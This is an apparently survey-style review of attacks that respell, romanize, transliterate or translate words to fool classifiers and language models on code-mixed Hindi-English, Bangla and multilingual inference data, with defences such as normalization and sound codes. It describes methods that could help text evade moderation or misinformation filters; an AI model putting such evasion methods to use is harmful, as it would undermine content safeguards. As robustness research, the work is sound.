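Some respellings change the meaning of a sentence because they happen to spell another word, although Das and colleagues state that their changes don't alter meaning. *Elevating Code-mixed Text Handling through Auditory Information of Words* gives the example of "yar", Hindi for "friend", and the English "year", which get the same code in a system that groups words by sound. Adding one vowel turns "yar" into "year", and added vowels are among the most common variations in the Roman Urdu messages. An attack can therefore make this change while closely following people's spelling habits.

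Repeating letters can also change a word's meaning, since vowel length distinguishes words in Hindi. "Kam" means "little" and "kaam" means "work", so doubling the vowel in "paise kam hai" ("there isn't much money") produces something about money and work. Swapping consonants made at the same place in the mouth, as Ghosh and colleagues do in native script, can turn पल (*pal*, "moment") into फल (*phal*, "fruit"). This happens in English too, where one of TextBugger's respellings of "garbage" was "garage". Collections of real errors also include changes from one word to another. An example from Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues replaces the Hindi और ("and") with रख ("put"), and a German one replaces "hören" ("hear") with "hörten" ("heard").

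Attacks that switch languages also risk mistranslating words. In a sample from *AdvCodeMix*, the phrase "damn dumb gal" becomes "damn goonga ladki". "Goonga" means unable to speak, so the phrase no longer insults the girl's intelligence. The classifier changed its answer from "neutral" to "positive", and the change in meaning may be part of the reason.

An attack can still be valid when a respelling matches another word. Readers of romanized Hindi often meet ambiguous spellings, and many people type "kam" for both "kaam" (work) and "kam" (less). Someone who reads "kya baat hai year", with "year" in place of "yaar", will probably understand "that's great, man" and still consider it positive. Validity depends on whether readers would give the altered message the same label, and none of the Hindi-English or Bengali-English experiments reports asking them. A program could at least flag respellings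 that appear in a Hindi or English word list, so that bilingual readers could check those first.

The share of bad examples could be substantial. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* used a program to turn English posts into Tamil-English ones and discarded about 25% of the results because the meaning had drifted, the text was malformed or the label no longer fitted. That figure doesn't carry over directly, because rewriting a whole post offers more chances for error than respelling two words, though the difference is smaller when eight words out of 12 are respelled. Some of the drop in mBERT's F1 from 0.892 to 0.482 on Hindi-English may come from messages whose correct label had changed or become unclear.

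## Attacks that change a word's script or language

Phonetic respelling keeps a Hindi word in Hindi and in Latin letters, but an attacker can also write the word in another script or replace it with a translation. The respelling experiments provide little evidence of how well these attacks work. *AdvCodeMix* tries a language switch only after both kinds of respelling and doesn't report separate results for it. In the English-Swahili scam texts, translating key phrases had little effect on the classifiers. Attacks that search through many translations reduce performance far more, but they also produce sentences that few bilinguals would write.

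### Three ways to rewrite one word

The Hindi word शादी means "wedding" or "marriage", and people who type it in Latin letters often write "shaadi".

| Operation | Example | What stays the same | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of script | शादी to "shaadi" | The word, its meaning and roughly its sound | A transliterator |
| Phonetic respelling | "shaadi" to "shadi" | The word, its meaning, its script and roughly its sound | A list of interchangeable letters |
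| Translation | "shaadi" to "wedding" | The meaning, if the program picks the right sense | A bilingual dictionary, or a translated sentence and a word aligner |

Changing a word's script gives the classifier completely different vocabulary entries, even though readers pronounce the word the same way. Romanizing शादी also requires choosing a spelling, such as "shaadi" or "shadi". If the classifier then fails, the cause could be the script or the spelling.

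Translation changes both a word's letters and its sound. "Shaadi" means "wedding" in "shaadi mein aana" ("come to the wedding") but "marriage" in "das saal ki shaadi" ("ten years of marriage"), and a dictionary entry lists both translations without showing which one fits a given sentence. In code-mixed text, all three operations also depend on word-level language identification, as the edits in *AdvCodeMix* do.

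### Where the tools fail

Transliteration is hardest from Latin letters back to native script. The fixed rules that Jawad and colleagues applied to romanized Bangla reproduced at most 14% of the utterances exactly. Trained converters do better, but *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) reports more errors on inputs of fewer than five words, which are often ambiguous. An attack that converts one word at a time gives the converter even less context. *Processing South Asian Languages Written in the Latin Script* (2020), which introduced the Dakshina dataset, reports that the best model for Sindhi, the language with the least training data of the 12, was non-neural.

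Language identification requires text with each word's language labelled, and most language pairs have very little. *A Fast, Compact, Accurate Model for Language Identification of Codemixed Text* (2018) aims to cover 100 languages. It describes labelling every combination by hand as infeasible and instead uses two million artificial mixed examples generated from monolingual text. Unusual spellings cause further errors. *Detect Language of Transliterated Texts* (2020) describes a tagger based on syllable sounds, which scored a word and a close respelling alike but became less consistent as the spellings moved further apart. In a heavily respelled message, an attack may therefore look up a word in the wrong language.

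Some languages have no usable dictionary, so Tan and Joty (2021), in *Code-Mixing on Sesame Street*, left Swahili and Urdu out of one attack. Their other attack uses a word aligner, which matches the words of a sentence with their counterparts in a translation. The aligner often mistakenly matched the English "the" with the Chinese 的, which marks possession. It worked better when two languages had a similar word order, as English and French do. Hindi and Bengali normally put the verb last, so they are probably harder to align with English. *BanglaShield* builds its code-mixed prompts with the same aligner and may contain similar errors.

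A large language model can do all of these tasks, but it too may do them badly in smaller languages. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 rewrite English quiz questions as mixtures of English and one of 12 other languages. Native speakers rated each version on five-point scales for how well it kept the meaning and how natural it sounded. For meaning, Bengali-English versions averaged about 4.9, but versions mixing English with Toba Batak, a language of Indonesia, averaged 2.7 at best. The Toba Batak ratings for meaning and naturalness are almost identical throughout, so the raters may not have judged the two separately.

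### Romanizing part of a Bangla text

Bangla posts often contain some words in Latin letters. Haider, Ishmam and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of LLMs to Transliteration Perturbations in Bangla*, imitated this by romanizing about 20% of each text with a fine-tuned version of BanglaT5, a Bangla text-generation model. The rest stayed in Bangla script, and no word changed language, so these are tests of mixed scripts and not of code-mixing. They selected the text to romanize in three ways:

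- **Random words:** every word had a 20% chance.
- **Random sentences:** every sentence had a 20% chance.
- **Salient words:** BanglaBERT, a BERT-type model for Bangla, ranked the words by how much attention they received across its layers, and the top 20% changed script. This is meant to imitate an attack.

The classification tests use 1,568 texts labelled for sentiment (SentNoB), 2,000 news items labelled as real or fake (BanFakeNews) and 750 texts labelled for hate speech (BanglaHateSpeech). The table shows accuracy in per cent.

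| Dataset | Model | Original | Random words | Random sentences | Salient words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.19 | 65.96 | 62.92 | 65.78 |
| | GPT-4o | 65.83 | 64.88 | 59.90 | 63.18 |
| | Qwen-2.5 32B | 56.57 | 52.00 | 48.00 | 50.00 |
| | Llama-3 70B | 48.18 | 48.69 | 49.90 | 45.23 |
| | BanglaBERT | 49.50 | 48.05 | 41.30 | 47.48 |
| Fake news | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.42 | 59.71 | 61.82 | 55.00 |
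| | GPT-4o | 85.93 | 84.94 | 85.80 | 84.90 |
| | Qwen-2.5 32B | 78.00 | 72.45 | 76.77 | 71.00 |
| | Llama-3 70B | 75.36 | 82.47 | 80.16 | 78.74 |
| | BanglaBERT | 93.00 | 48.60 | 57.60 | 48.80 |
| Hate speech | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.56 | 87.67 | 83.78 | 86.10 |
| | GPT-4o | 82.13 | 80.00 | 77.33 | 79.73 |
| | Qwen-2.5 32B | 84.00 | 81.00 | 72.00 | 77.00 |
| | Llama-3 70B | 59.39 | 58.38 | 65.66 | 58.60 |
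| | BanglaBERT | 92.27 | 88.00 | 59.87 | 77.33 |

Targeting salient words lowered accuracy only slightly more than targeting random words. Accuracy was lower with salient words in 13 of the 15 comparisons, and the median difference over all 15 was 1.6 points. BanglaBERT had by far the largest gap, on hate speech (77.33% with salient words, 88.00% with random words), perhaps because the salient words were chosen using its own attention.

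This is weak evidence about real attacks, because the salient-word test is closer to random noise than to a direct attack. BanglaBERT ranked the words once for all five models, and the program didn't check whether a change fooled the model under test or try another if it failed. Attention weights are also a poor guide to which words matter.

The most striking result is on fake news, where romanizing random words reduced BanglaBERT's accuracy to 48.60% and its macro-F1 to 32.71. A classifier that gives every article the same label and is right 48.6% of the time would have an F1 of $2 \times 0.486 / (1 + 0.486) = 0.654$ for that label and 0 for the other, which average to 0.327. BanglaBERT therefore seems to have put every article in one class. Choosing the words more carefully couldn't have made the scores much worse, so this result doesn't show whether targeting helps. The model may have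 learned to treat Latin letters as a sign of one class, though this is a guess.

In sentiment and hate speech classification, romanizing whole sentences harmed every model except Llama-3 more than romanizing scattered words did. A text with only one sentence ends up either fully romanized or unchanged, and full romanization leaves the model no familiar words. In fake news classification, the pattern mostly reversed.

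Haider and colleagues consider GPT-4o and Llama-3 the more robust of the large models, which is fair for GPT-4o. Llama-3 started at 48% accuracy on sentiment and 59% on hate speech, and its accuracy went up in six of the nine tests, which looks more like erratic answers than robustness. Qwen's results are also less certain than they appear. Nine of its 12 accuracies are whole percentages, and no whole number of correct answers out of 1,568 gives 52.00%. All 12 fit samples of 98 to 100 texts, which have a margin of error of about 7 to 10 points either way.

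They also tested translation and summarization. In translation, BanglaT5's BLEU score fell from 0.241 to 0.180 with either random or salient words, and to 0.027 with random sentences. Claude's score rose from 0.215 to 0.262 with salient words. In summarization, every model scored close to zero on the original text, so the scores could hardly fall.

In another test, Haider and colleagues romanized between 20% and 100% of each fake-news text given to GPT-4o. Romanizing more words gradually lowered its scores. When they romanized sentences instead, the scores dipped at 80% and recovered at 100%, which they attribute to the model's difficulty with partly romanized text. But accuracy stayed between roughly 84% and 87%, so chance could explain the recovery. They blame most of the losses on tokenizers, arguing that WordPiece and SentencePiece handle mixed scripts worse than BPE does. The large models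 also differ from BanglaBERT in size and training data, so the experiment can't confirm this.

Romanized text isn't always harder for a language model. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026), a study of derogatory Bangla, found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b correctly interpreted 96.23% of the items in Latin letters but 79.25% in Bangla script. These percentages match 51 and 42 out of 53, so the gap may be just nine items. Winata and colleagues found no consistent advantage for either script in Bengali, Hindi, Marathi or Urdu mixed with English. On Bengali-English questions, GPT-OSS-20B had a higher F1 with native script (17.7, versus 11.8 with Latin letters), but Llama 3.3 had a higher F1 with Latin letters (17.4, versus 15.8 with native script).

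### Searching through translations

Tan and Joty attacked natural language inference models, which read two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Their test set, XNLI, has 5,010 such pairs, each in 15 languages. The models were trained on English examples only. The attacks start from the English pairs and replace parts of either sentence.

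Both attacks look for the version $x'$ with the highest loss,

$$x' = \arg\max_{x_c \in X} \mathcal{L}(y, M(x_c))$$

where $X$ is the set of versions that the substitutions allow, $y$ is the correct label, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the model $M$ gives that label less probability. The search moves through the text position by position and, in the main experiments, keeps only the most damaging version at each step. Unlike the search in *AdvCodeMix*, it doesn't rank the words first, and it has no limit on how many it may change.

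PolyGloss, the word-level attack, looks up each word in bilingual dictionaries and discards any translation that doesn't also appear in a translation of the whole sentence. If the French version of a sentence about a river contains "rive", for instance, the attack can't replace "bank" with "banque". This filter needs a translation system but no tool for identifying word senses.

Bumblebee, the phrase-level attack, translates the whole sentence, aligns the translation with the original and replaces phrases in the original with their translations. A grammar rule blocks a replacement if the previous word is in the same language as the replacement and the new words would disrupt the phrase's syntax. One hypothesis, "We didn't know where the people were traveling to", became "We didn't know where les gens allaient". XLM-R's prediction then changed from "entailment" to "neutral".

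The table gives accuracy on XNLI for Bumblebee. In the random version, a program picks the replacements without consulting the model.

| Model | Clean | Random, all languages | Attack, all languages | Attack, Hindi only, Devanagari | Attack, Hindi only, Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | 79.85 | 75.04 | 8.18 | 61.35 | 41.97 |
| XLM-R base | 74.06 | 65.19 | 3.53 | 48.62 | 30.01 |
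| mBERT | 65.66 | 59.17 | 4.45 | 37.70 | 23.41 |
| Unicoder | 73.69 | 65.55 | 3.61 | 49.34 | 30.00 |

Using 14 languages, Bumblebee reduced XLM-R large's accuracy from 79.85% to 8.18%, far below the 33% expected from guessing. Random replacements lowered the same model's accuracy by less than 5 points, so the search caused most of the drop. The 89.75% success rate that Tan and Joty report is the relative drop in accuracy. However, the 79.85% is an average over all 15 languages, and the attack starts from English, where these models almost certainly do better. The attack therefore probably flipped a slightly larger share of the correct answers than they report.

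Much of the damage comes from mixing many languages at once. In one example, the premise begins in Russian, continues with a Swahili word and finishes in English, and the hypothesis is half Chinese. XLM-R large was still 61.35% accurate when the attack could add only Hindi, in Devanagari. Adding languages helped the attack much more than widening the search. Swahili alone gave a success rate of 48.5% against XLM-R base. Adding French raised it to 69.1%, and Spanish to 75.7%, but keeping three candidate versions at each step instead of one raised it only to 49.7%.

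The Hindi results are the most relevant to code-mixed classifiers. Tan and Joty repeated the attack after converting the Hindi replacements to Latin letters with Dakshina's dictionaries. Accuracy fell by a further 14 to 19 points for every model, even XLM-R, whose pretraining data included similar text. This might be because the romanized spellings were rare or ambiguous, or because the word-by-word conversion introduced errors, but the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

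Mixing English with languages that have little pretraining text often lowered accuracy more. XLM-R base scored 42.09% on English mixed with Urdu, 38.54% with Swahili and 36.96% with Filipino, compared with 54.33% with Russian. Vietnamese and Afrikaans were exceptions. Accuracy fell to 36.32% with Vietnamese, which has plenty of pretraining text, but only to 49.30% with Afrikaans, which has the least of all the languages tested.

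PolyGloss did less damage than Bumblebee with a similar set of languages. Using 12 languages besides English, it reduced XLM-R large's accuracy to 28.28% with the filter and 6.06% without it. The unfiltered attack may have done more damage because its replacements often have the wrong sense and change the sentence's meaning. Tan and Joty argue that the number of options matters more, because adding 18 languages reduced accuracy to 8.76% even with the filter. This shows that extra options alone can cause such a drop, but wrong senses may still have contributed in the unfiltered test.

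On XNLI, models also often rely on words that the premise and hypothesis share, and translation removes this overlap. Putting the two sentences in different languages, with no attack, lowered XLM-R base's accuracy from 74.06% to 66.09%. Sentiment and offence classifiers read only one message, so part of the damage measured on XNLI may not carry over to them.

These models are also old. Newer systems still do worse on code-mixed text, though the losses are smaller when no adversarial search chooses which words to change. *PolyGuard* (2025) reports considerable performance drops on code-switched red-teaming prompts for all but one moderation model, and the language models that Winata and colleagues tested lost about 11% of their F1 on average.

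### Sentence labels and word labels

Birshert and Artemova (2021), in *Call Larisa Ivanovna*, attacked mBERT and XLM-R models that label both an air-travel request's intent (what the request is for) and its slots (the words that give details such as the departure city). Their results therefore separate the harm to sentence labels from the harm to word labels. The requests are in English, German, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese, with 893 test requests in each language. Some of the models were trained on all seven languages and others on English alone.

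Their attacks resemble PolyGloss and Bumblebee but mix in only one language at a time. They go through the words in random order and keep a replacement unless it lowers the loss. The word-level attack machine-translates each word without context, so "what are the flights" becomes "what sind die flights". The phrase-level attack takes its replacements from an aligned translation of the whole request.

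| Training languages | Attack | Intent accuracy | Slot F1 | Requests with every label right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | None | 98% | 0.95 | 83% |
| | Word-level | 88% | 0.60 | 14% |
| | Phrase-level | 95% | 0.70 | 35% |
| English only | None | 92% | 0.88 | 60% |
| | Word-level | 77% | 0.48 | 5% |
| | Phrase-level | 80% | 0.55 | 10% |

For models trained on all seven languages, the word-level attack reduced intent accuracy by about a tenth and slot F1 by more than a third. The share of fully correct requests fell the most because one wrong slot makes the whole request incorrect. Several words usually indicate the same intent, and most requests in this kind of data are for flights, but a slot label may depend on a single word, which the attack may have replaced. When a replacement is longer than the original, the attack must also assign slot labels to the new words, and any labeling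 mistake counts against the model.

Sentiment and offence classification resemble intent recognition more than slot filling, so the fall from 83% to 14% is a poor guide to them. The intent results suggest that mixing in one other language moderately reduces accuracy on sentence-level labels, and reduces it less when the model has learned the task in both languages. Tan and Joty's models had no such training, which may help explain their larger losses. However, the intent results don't cover Hindi or Bengali, and air-travel requests are more formulaic than social-media posts.

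### Whether bilinguals write like this

Tan and Joty asked bilingual people to write code-mixed versions of some of the English sentences given to Bumblebee. For "Everything I say is true", a Hindi speaker wrote "Everything I say, sach hai", switching to Hindi for the last part. Bumblebee produced "jo I say is true", where "jo" is a relative pronoun meaning roughly "which". The difference is larger in a longer example about organizing the American government. The bilingual version begins "Americans ko yeh bhi sochna hai", a Hindi sentence with an English noun. Bumblebee's version includes "also vichar kese to karna it-organizing", which isn't a sentence in either language.

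Kodali, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *From Human Judgements to Predictive Models*, collected ratings of how acceptable people find 16,642 Hindi-English sentences. They illustrate the problem with three ways of saying "I conduct research on code-mixing":

- "main code-mixing par research karta hoon" is acceptable.
- "I do shodhkarya on code-mixing" is grammatical but unnatural.
- "main conduct research code-mixing par" is clearly unacceptable.

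Dictionary attacks tend to produce sentences like the one with "shodhkarya", the Hindi word for "research". The translation is correct, but Hindi speakers often use the English word. Filtering by how much a sentence mixes languages wouldn't help. The acceptable sentence has a CMI score of 33.3, between the other two at 20 and 40, and across the whole dataset CMI and similar measures correlate poorly with people's ratings.

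Winata and colleagues compared four ways of mixing languages and had native speakers rate the naturalness of the resulting text from 1 to 5. The models averaged an F1 of 16.9 on the original English questions.

| Instruction to GPT-5.2 | Naturalness, all pairs | Romanized Bengali-English | Romanized Hindi-English | Models' average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace words or phrases at random | 3.53 | 3.79 | 4.10 | 14.5 |
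| Mix naturally | 3.68 | 4.03 | 4.31 | 14.6 |
| Mix naturally, keep English grammar | 2.99 | 3.05 | 3.89 | 14.9 |
| Mix naturally, keep the other language's grammar | 3.88 | 4.51 | 4.54 | 14.4 |

Raters liked the versions with English grammar least, and both 2021 studies insert foreign words into English sentences. Inserting English words into a Hindi or Bengali sentence would probably produce more natural text. Raters also gave Hindi-English slightly higher scores when it was written in Devanagari, but they explained that people mostly use Latin letters in informal messages.

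Models also learn different things from natural and artificial code-mixed text. Santy, Srinivasan and Choudhury (2021) found in *BERTologiCoMix* that fine-tuning mBERT on natural code-mixed text improved it the most, so artificial text is not a full substitute.

### The case for worst-case tests, and the main objection

Tan and Joty acknowledge that their sentences don't fully reproduce real code-mixing. But real code-mixed text is expensive to collect and label for every combination of languages, and they argue that a model's accuracy on their sentences can serve as a lower bound for its accuracy on real text. If a model can handle the worst mixture a program can find, it should handle the milder mixtures people write. Birshert and Artemova make the same argument.

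Accuracy after the attack would be a strict lower bound on accuracy on real messages only if the attack could produce the messages that people write and the search always found the worst version. Neither condition holds. An attack that replaces parts of an English sentence is unlikely to produce "Americans ko yeh bhi sochna hai", and a search that keeps one version at each step can miss worse ones. An accuracy of 8% after the attack is so low that accuracy on real text is very likely higher. But a model that scores 70% after the attack could still score lower on real messages, for instance if they use spellings that the attack never tried.

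The objection is that unnatural sentences instead measure how well a model copes with broken text. Bilingual readers might also get the label wrong after reading "also vichar kese to karna it-organizing". Neither of the 2021 studies reports human accuracy on the altered text, so they can't show how many of the failures a competent reader would avoid. Birshert and Artemova leave the plausibility of their sentences to future work.

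The results from Winata and colleagues weaken this objection a little. The models did best on the least natural versions of the questions, though only by half a point, so unnaturalness alone doesn't make a text hard. But GPT-5.2 wrote those questions as whole sentences, and they are much more coherent than many of Bumblebee's.

How natural the test sentences need to be depends on the purpose of the test. Measuring how a classifier treats ordinary Hindi-English posts requires messages that people have written. Tests of evasion can include awkward sentences, because an attacker only needs the intended readers to understand them. Tan and Joty point out that their attacks could help people get text past misinformation filters while keeping it intelligible to multilingual readers. But a Hindi-English audience would not understand a mixture of Russian, Swahili and Chinese, so the attack that adds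 only romanized Hindi is a better guide to the risk of evasion than the headline result.

The ratings from Kodali and colleagues can help measure how much an attack depends on unnatural sentences. They trained language models to predict the acceptability of Hindi-English sentences, and these models outperformed predictors based on mixing measures such as CMI. An attack could use one of these models to reject the least acceptable candidates. Researchers could then compare the attack's success rate with and without the filter, and ask bilingual readers to label the sentences that pass, to see how many failures remain on text that people might write.

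## Defences that change what the model reads

An attacker alters a message before the classifier reads it, and a defender can alter it again. The defender might convert all variants of a word to one spelling, write romanized words in their native script, add a code for the sound of each word, or do without the subword tokenizer. Standardizing the text gives the clearest guarantee. If a program $N$ standardizes each message before the classifier $F$ labels it, then for a message $x$ and a respelled version $x'$,

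$$N(x') = N(x) \implies F(N(x')) = F(N(x))$$

A respelling that $N$ undoes completely therefore can't change the label. But $N$ may also give two different words the same form, and then the classifier can't tell them apart. For example, turning every "aa" into "a" protects against doubled vowels, but it also merges the Hindi words "kaam" ("work") and "kam" ("little").

### Choosing one spelling for each word

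A normalizer for Hindi-English text might take in "khubsurat", "khubsoorat" or "khbsurt" ("beautiful") and return whichever spelling is most common. *Automatic Normalization of Word Variations in Code-Mixed Social Media Text* describes a way to find such groups of variants without a dictionary. The team trained word vectors on 500,000 tweets, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. They also compared spellings after removing the vowels, reducing repeated letters to one and replacing digits with the words they stand for ("2" becomes "to"). The similarity of words $a$ and $b$ is

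$$f(a, b) = \begin{cases} \cos(u_a, u_b) & \text{if } d(a, b) \leq \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the word vectors and $d$ is the Levenshtein distance between the stripped spellings. All three spellings of "khubsurat" become "khbsrt", so the distance between them is 0.

A higher $\epsilon$ catches more variants but groups more unrelated words. The team checked the groups of 500 random words by hand:

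| Allowed distance $\epsilon$ | Words per group | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 4.5 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 7.2 | 28.1% |
| 3 | 11.4 | 47.7% |

The normalizer's edit-distance limit of 1 is too strict for some respellings and too loose for some pairs of different words. Without their vowels, the Bengali spellings "bhalo" and "valo" become "bhl" and "vl", which are two edits apart, so a Bengali version of this normalizer would keep them separate. The Hindi words "hai" ("is") and "nai" ("not") become "h" and "n", which are one edit apart, so only their vectors can keep them from being merged. Opposites often have similar vectors of this kind because people use opposites in similar sentences.

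Normalizing the text raised the accuracy of ten Hindi-English sentiment classifiers by 0.5 to 2.7 points, with the best going from 69.7% to 71.4%. All ten predate transformers, and the team didn't test them against an attack. The method only has vectors for spellings that occur at least five times in the tweets, so if an attacker invents a spelling, the normalizer has no group for it and leaves it unchanged.

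Normalization can also remove useful information. A sentiment classifier that reads "so good" instead of "soooooo goood" loses the emphasis.

### Writing romanized words in their native script

Back-transliteration also standardizes the text, because "likhna" and "likna" both become लिखना if the converter recognizes the word. It also puts the text in a script for which multilingual models usually have more pretraining data. The standard tools are trained on pairs of romanized and native-script words. *Beyond Specialization* (2025) describes IndicXlit, a transformer that reads a word one Latin letter at a time and writes it in the script of whichever of 21 Indian languages the user specifies. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* introduced 1.8 million pairs for Hindi and 975,000 for Bengali, so training data is no longer scarce for the largest languages.

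More pairs can't settle what a converter should do when several words share a spelling. "Main" in a Hindi-English message may be मैं ("I"), में ("in") or the English word "main". People often write में as "mein", but when Kirefu, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *The University of Edinburgh's Submission to the WMT22 Code-Mixing Shared Task (MixMT)*, trained a program to romanize Hindi, it wrote "main". A converter that handles each word $r$ separately returns

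$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_w P(w \mid r)$$

which is the same every time $r$ occurs. Given "main ghar main hoon" ("I am at home"), which should become मैं घर में हूँ, it must get at least one "main" wrong. A converter that reads the whole sentence estimates $P(w \mid r, \text{context})$ instead and can get both right.

Kirefu and colleagues also converted romanized Hindi-English text word by word into Devanagari to make training data. They kept the top four candidates for each word because the correct one wasn't always first. A classifier normally reads only one version of a message, so it would get the wrong word whenever the top candidate was wrong. The entrants to *IndoNLP 2025* (2025), a competition on this kind of conversion, used more context than single words. One team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to convert whole Hindi sentences. Another converted Sinhala, the main language of Sri Lanka, using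 a dictionary, spelling rules and a step for resolving ambiguous words.

How much a converter can recover also depends on what the romanization kept. *On Romanization for Model Transfer Between Scripts in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) compared two romanization programs, uconv and uroman. Uroman merged more words, cutting the number of distinct words in the training text by 14% on average, against 10% for uconv. Character-level transformers restored the original script much better from uconv's output, and did well with as few as 10,000 training sentences. However, these programs always romanize a word the same way, while people's spellings vary.

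For code-mixed text, the system must also decide which words to convert. If its language tagger labels the Hindi "bus" ("just") in the office message as English, the word stays in Latin letters. An attacker could look for respellings that cause tagging or conversion errors, but none of these studies tested a whole system against such an attack.

### Health messages in two scripts

The strongest evidence for back-transliteration comes from *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025), which uses 3,156 real WhatsApp messages sent to an Indian nonprofit that advises pregnant women and new mothers. The messages are in English, Hindi, Telugu, Kannada, Marathi, Punjabi and Nepali. Large language models labelled each message as an emergency, not an emergency, or too vague to tell.

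According to the abstract of the December 2025 version, F1 was 5 to 12 points lower on romanized messages than on native script. Results for individual languages vary much more than these overall averages. Among the five best models, the loss ranges from 2.5 points (GPT-4o on Hindi) to 26.4 (Qwen3 on Kannada). The averages probably understate the loss in a typical language, because Hindi has the smallest gaps and makes up 40% of the romanized messages but only 14% of the native-script ones.

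The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the romanized messages, either in native script or in English, and tested two models on the results:

| What the model reads | GPT-4o, F1 | Llama 4, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Native-script messages | 81.3 | 77.6 |
| Romanized messages | 75.3 | 73.0 |
| Romanized messages rewritten in native script | 80.1 | 76.4 |
| Romanized messages translated into English | 77.5 | 76.0 |

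Rewriting in native script closed 80% of the gap for GPT-4o and 74% for Llama 4. But Jawad and colleagues found that converting Bangla dialect text back to native script didn't help. The converters probably explain most of the difference, because the Bangla experiment used error-prone letter-by-letter rules, while GPT-4o could use the rest of the message to work out each word. The tasks also differ, since a wrong word that wouldn't change a triage label can still make a translation worse.

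GPT-4o may have corrected the spelling as well as changed the script, because a language model has to supply the missing vowels when it rewrites "Tika kb lgega isko" ("when will this one get the vaccine") in Devanagari. Khullar and colleagues could separate the two effects by also having GPT-4o rewrite the messages in standard romanized spelling. If that closed the gap equally well, the change of script would be unnecessary.

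The labels are another weak point. For most messages, the "correct" label is a majority vote of GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 and Qwen3, which were also among the models tested. For labelling, they had the advantage of being given the medical adviser's reply as well as the message. On 300 messages labelled by people with clinical training, the vote had an F1 of 89.8, but it identified only 46.7% of the messages that those people considered too vague. This category matters most here because the tested models wrongly assigned it to 20% of romanized messages, compared with 11% of native-script ones. Llama 4 wasn't part of the vote and still gained 3.4 points from the rewritten text, so agreement between GPT-4o's output and its own labels doesn't fully explain the improvement.

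Khullar and colleagues argue that the models understand romanized messages but fail to act on what they understand. Claude, for instance, described the vaccine question correctly and then called it too vague to classify. This would fit a classifier close to the boundary between two labels, but a model's explanation is a poor guide to how it reached its answer. As further evidence, the researchers report that two models were less certain of each next token in romanized text (for GPT-OSS-20B, 5.6 bits of entropy against 3.6). That comparison is hard to interpret because tokens differ in size between scripts. A model that splits one Devanagari letter into several tokens can predict the later ones easily.

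They also estimate that the gap could cause nearly 2 million extra errors at the nonprofit. They multiply the 41 million people the nonprofit has reached by the 56% they assume write in Latin letters, then by an average loss of 8.5%. This treats F1 points as an error rate and assumes that everyone sends one message. More directly, the five best models missed 7.7% of emergencies in romanized messages and 6.5% in native script.

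Among the romanized messages, the five best models averaged an F1 of 80.3 on those that mixed in another language, usually English, and 70.4 on those that didn't. English words may help the models interpret the rest of the message, or people may use English for medical terms that make the label obvious. Either way, back-transliteration may help less on code-mixed messages than the overall gap suggests, and a converter that mistakenly rewrites the English words could make classification worse. These are also ordinary messages, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would perform when an attacker chooses the spellings.

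### A code for the sound of each word

Mamta, Ahmad and Ekbal tried a different approach in *Elevating Code-mixed Text Handling through Auditory Information of Words*. Instead of replacing a word with a standard form, they kept the word and added a code for its sound, so that the model could use either. The codes come from SOUNDEX, an old method for matching surnames in historical records. It works as follows:

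1. Keep the first letter.
2. Drop the vowels, along with *h*, *w* and *y*.
3. Replace the other consonants with digits: 1 for *b, f, p, v*; 2 for *c, g, j, k, q, s, x, z*; 3 for *d, t*; 4 for *l*; 5 for *m, n*; 6 for *r*. Neighbouring letters with the same digit count once.
4. Cut the code to three digits or fill it up with zeros.

The code for "movie" keeps the M, drops the vowels and encodes the one remaining consonant, *v*, which gives M100. "Moovee" has the same consonants, so it gets the same code. A classifier that has learned what M100 means can recognize the word even if the tokenizer splits "moovee" into unfamiliar pieces.

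The researchers tried two ways of combining words $t_1, \dots, t_n$ with their codes $s_1, \dots, s_n$. SOUNDEX Masked Language Modelling (SMLM) puts all the codes after the sentence, and SOUNDEX Aligned Masked Language Modelling (SAMLM) puts each code straight after its word:

$$\text{SMLM: } (t_1, t_2, \dots, t_n, \text{separator}, s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n) \qquad \text{SAMLM: } (t_1, s_1, t_2, s_2, \dots, t_n, s_n)$$

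SMLM turns "movie flop thi" ("the movie was a flop") into "movie flop thi", a separator and "M100 F410 T000". SAMLM turns it into "movie M100 flop F410 thi T000". The tokenizer may split both words and codes into several pieces, so with SMLM the model has to learn which code belongs to which word. SAMLM makes this easier by putting each code right after its word.

Before fine-tuning, the researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa further on these sequences. They masked 15% of the tokens at random and minimized

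$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid \text{the other tokens in the sequence})$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the masked tokens. If the mask falls on "movie", the model can use M100 and the rest of the sentence to predict it. If it falls on M100, the model can use "movie". In this way the model learns to connect words with codes, and context helps it distinguish words that share a code. Fine-tuning and testing use the same kind of sequence.

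### How the sound codes hold up under attack

Mamta and colleagues compared five versions of each model. The first was only fine-tuned on the task, and the second also had continued pretraining on code-mixed text without any codes. The third, PhoneMLM, had phonetic transcriptions after the sentence in place of SOUNDEX codes. The other two were SMLM and SAMLM. For Hindi-English, the extra pretraining used 33,014 sentences, and the tests covered sentiment (776 Facebook posts) and offensive language (478 tweets).

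The attack is the phonetic part of *AdvCodeMix*. The researchers ran it directly against each version, and also did a transfer test with messages built against the plain model. These are the accuracies for BERT on Hindi-English sentiment, in per cent:

| Version of BERT | Before | Transfer test | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 67.87 | | 37.93 |
| Continued pretraining | 68.64 | 57.54 | 41.16 |
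| PhoneMLM | 68.68 | 60.93 | 43.81 |
| SMLM | 69.33 | 61.55 | 54.00 |
| SAMLM | 70.36 | 63.01 | 62.50 |

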